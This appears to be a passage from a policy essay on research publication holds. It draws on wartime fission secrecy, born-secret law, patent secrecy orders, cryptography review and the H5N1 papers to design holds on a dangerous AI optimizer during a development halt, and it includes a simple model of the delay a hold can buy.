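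A second attempt worked better. Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. Tate (1940), the editor of the *Physical Review*, sent him a receipt for it dated 14 February. That spring, a senior colleague persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. German scientists later made the same measurement and got it wrong. They gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, the rare form of hydrogen in heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

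Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, because the two discoverers hadn't noticed the connection with fission. An authority that relies on researchers to recognise dangerous results can expect similar mistakes.

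Protests over the neptunium paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a voluntary review. Journal editors sent him fission papers they were unsure about, his committee read them, and he told the editors whether to print them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement very successful. It adds that the number of papers soon fell almost to nothing because most physicists had joined war work. AI researchers under a halt would have no secret project to join, so they would probably be less willing to give up publishing.

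Breit told editors he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the journal received two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941 and printed them in April 1946. Two of the authors, Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, so they still received credit despite the five-year delay.

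But nobody had settled who could end the hold. In March 1946 Tate had 18 withheld items ready to print and asked the president of the American Physical Society whether to go ahead. The president took three weeks to answer and referred him to Richard Tolman, a former head of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that no law required an editor to consult anyone, but that a prudent editor would ask the official then in charge of declassification. By then it was probably too late to stop the shorter papers.

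The physicists wanted to keep the discoveries from Germany while their own side used them to build a bomb. Their success is evidence that holding back publication can slow the spread of a method, but they never tried to stop the discoverers from using it.

### Information that is secret from birth

After the war, Congress made the hold automatic for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are secret unless the government declassifies them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government doesn't have to show that anyone leaked the information or that an official ever classified it.

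The main test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only public information. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, first blocked publication on 9 March and granted a longer injunction later that month.

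Warren didn't think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but he found that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He accepted that other countries might eventually build one, but thought delay was still worthwhile. He also reasoned that wrongly blocking publication would seriously damage press freedom, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war, which no later court could put right.

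The injunction failed because other people could find the same information. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how physicists at a government laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The government gave up after a newspaper published another letter, by an amateur named Charles Hansen. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine was under the ban for six months and nineteen days. It ran the article in November. The appeals court vacated the injunction without ruling on whether it had been constitutional.

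A born-secret rule would work badly for an effect-based limit. A physicist who sketches a bomb knows what the sketch is about, but the researcher with the optimizer can't know until April that her idea has a gain of 1.3. By then she may have discussed it with colleagues for weeks. A hold can fairly begin only when she learns the result, or when a pilot reaches the trigger for stopping.

### Prior restraint

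American lawyers call an order not to publish a prior restraint, and courts presume such orders unconstitutional. To justify one in the *Progressive* case, Judge Warren found that publication would cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A 1.3-fold gain equals about three months of progress at the trend of threefold a year, and a judge may not see that as comparable to a hydrogen bomb. Calling the method software wouldn't avoid the problem, because in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

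Two other kinds of hold look safer. The government could restrict the use of the method in training, which is much closer to regulating a factory than to censoring a magazine. It could also let a lab run bold experiments in return for a promise to accept holds. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise by a former CIA officer to submit his writings for review, and let the government take the profits from a book he had published without review. However, a court might scrutinize a lab's promise more closely if the lab had no real choice about making it. Neither approach would bind an outsider who heard about the method.

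### Patent secrecy orders

American patent law has had a working system of holds since 1951. If a government agency thinks an invention would endanger national security, the Patent Office can order the applicant to keep it secret. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed any number of times. The applicant can claim compensation and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office.

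At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government imposed 356 that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025.

Over the five years to 2024, the government imposed 674 secrecy orders and lifted 81. Annual renewal evidently does little to end holds when the agency that wanted the secrecy also decides whether to continue it. The research portfolio would produce about ten crossings a year, so if nobody lifted any holds, about 100 methods would be secret after a decade.

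Most secrecy orders cover inventions made with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so the orders on private inventors are a better comparison for an AI lab. There were 25 of these in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and 18 in 2025. They may be open to challenge as prior restraints, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no one who had tried.

Two orders on academic cryptographers went badly. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one in 1978 for an encryption device. The order carried a threat of two years in prison and gave no reason, duration or route of appeal. The government withdrew it within months, after public protests.

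In the other case, the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir and two colleagues had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing their secret code. They had already presented it at conferences, as Landau notes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*. When the order arrived, Shamir had to write to colleagues telling them to destroy their copies of the paper, according to *Moths to the Flame*. The government later lifted this order too. It could not have worked, because people in several countries had already heard the idea.

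### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The dispute over Davida's device was part of a larger conflict between academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Looking for a compromise, a study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, and was free to ignore the outcome.

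Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and objected to two, and that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before it could object, because journals were considering papers while it was reading them. An AI authority would have the same worry about a paper as important as the one that introduced the transformer.

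Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and an agency that understood the subject. Machine learning is much larger, and the NeurIPS conference alone received more than 20,000 submissions in 2025. Spending three working days on each would occupy about 270 full-time reviewers for a year. Scher's version is more manageable because it covers only high-risk organisations and researchers.

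A clause from the same period deals well with slow reviewers. In 1980 the National Science Foundation gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant on condition that he report any result that might need classification. He had to delay publication while officials reviewed it, but if they hadn't decided within 60 days, he could publish.

### The two influenza papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. By then doctors had confirmed more than 500 human cases of H5N1, mostly in people who had contact with birds, and about 60% of the patients had died. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert interviewed in *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), says the team followed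 every rule and was surprised by its success. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States and Japan had meanwhile submitted a paper on similar work.

In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details, in case someone used them to make a weapon. In March 2012 it reversed itself and supported publishing revised versions, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Leaving out the details would have required a way to share them with the flu researchers who needed them, and officials hadn't found a practical one.

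The Dutch government then held up Fouchier's paper on different grounds. On 7 March the health minister told parliament that sending the details outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). EU export rules exempted basic research, and Fouchier argued that his work qualified. Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov’t?* reported that he at first said he would publish without a permit. But he risked up to six years in prison, and he eventually applied under protest. He received the permit on 27 April. *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017) notes that Kawaoka's paper appeared in early May. Fouchier's followed in June, nine months after the Malta talk.

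His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had never needed a permit. It lost in September 2013, and the ruling meant similar studies would need permits too, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled that decision because Erasmus already had its permit and so had nothing to complain about. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, concluded that the legal basis for such permits was still unclear. After more than three years, researchers didn't know whether the rule applied to basic research, or whether they needed a permit for an e-mail or a conference talk.

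### Terms for the optimizer

These cases suggest using two holds in sequence. The first would begin automatically when the researcher reports her result and last 30 days while the authority checks the gain. If the authority doesn't decide in time, the hold on publication would lapse, as under Adleman's grant. The ban on use could continue until someone approves the method, because an official's delay shouldn't make it legal.

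The second would last a year and cover everything in the table above. The authority would need a power to renew it, because a fixed end date makes little sense for a method that the law prohibits. But a separate panel should decide on each renewal, and the hold on publication should end once the method is public elsewhere. The lab should also be able to appeal to a court that can hear evidence in private and must rule within, say, 60 days. *The Progressive* lacked this protection. When it asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, he classified his answer, and the magazine's own side wasn't allowed to read it.

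The authority can easily protect credit for a withheld paper by keeping a dated copy or a hash of it and confirming the date when the hold ends. But this does little to help someone applying for jobs next year. Szilard saw this problem in 1940 and proposed extra pay for young physicists who withheld their work. A confidential letter from the authority to hiring committees might also help, if it described the quality of the work without revealing the result.

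Compensation for the lab is harder to set. If the government paid the full commercial value of a gain of 1.3, which could exceed $200 million a year for a large company, it would reward labs for crossing the threshold. It would be safer to pay for the experiment, which used only about $2,000 of computing, and the cost of complying with the hold.

### Memory and leaks

If the researcher moves to another company, she will still remember the method and may find it difficult to design an optimizer there without drawing on it. The hold on use partly addresses this objection, because her new employer can't use the method in a monitored training run without a reviewer noticing an unknown algorithm.

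Leaks are a bigger threat to the hold on publication. Even the wartime bomb project failed to prevent them. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, and Williams relates in *The Fuchs Case* that his spying did not come to light until 1949. A new optimizer would be easier to leak than a bomb design, since a description of it may fit in a single sentence.

Withholding papers can also reveal a secret. During the Second World War, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was appearing monthly instead of twice a month. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. If a lab that usually publishes on optimizers suddenly stops, its competitors may draw a similar conclusion. Holding some harmless papers for the same 30 days would make it harder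 to infer anything from a missing paper.

### How much delay a hold can buy

Other groups may also find the method independently. Two teams separately made H5N1 transmissible at about the same time, and groups in New York and Paris both detected fission neutrons in early 1939. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who opposed secrecy set out in late 1945 to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish what they learned. Rediscovery took longer for the encryption method now called RSA, which a British intelligence agency secretly invented in 1973 and academics found again four years later.

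A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that without a hold the lab would publish today, and that n other groups are working on the same idea. Each has a constant chance of finding it, at a rate of r per year, independently of the others. The first to succeed publishes at once, and nobody leaks. A hold of H years then delays publication by an average of

(1 − e^(−nrH)) / (nr)

years. The table assumes that each group would need two years on average, so r = 0.5.

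| Other groups | Three-month hold | One-year hold | Unlimited hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 months | 9.4 months | 24 months |
| 4 | 2.4 months | 5.2 months | 6.0 months |
| 10 | 1.7 months | 2.4 months | 2.4 months |

With ten other groups, extending the hold beyond a year adds almost no delay. Leaks make less difference than the number of groups in this example. If 20 people know the method and each has a 2% chance a year of revealing it, leaks add 0.4 a year to the total rate. With four other groups, this reduces the delay from a one-year hold from 5.2 months to 4.5.

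The result depends heavily on whether the other groups are under the same rule. If all of them must report and hold what they find, nobody publishes, and a group can get the method before the hold ends only by discovering it independently. A one-year hold then delays a typical group by 9.4 months, however many groups there are. About four of the ten would still find the method within the year, so the authority would have five labs to watch instead of one. The ban on use would matter more with each rediscovery.

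The two-year assumption may be far too generous once AI agents do the research. If each group needed two months on average, four groups outside the rule would reduce the delay to about 15 days, even if the hold had no time limit.
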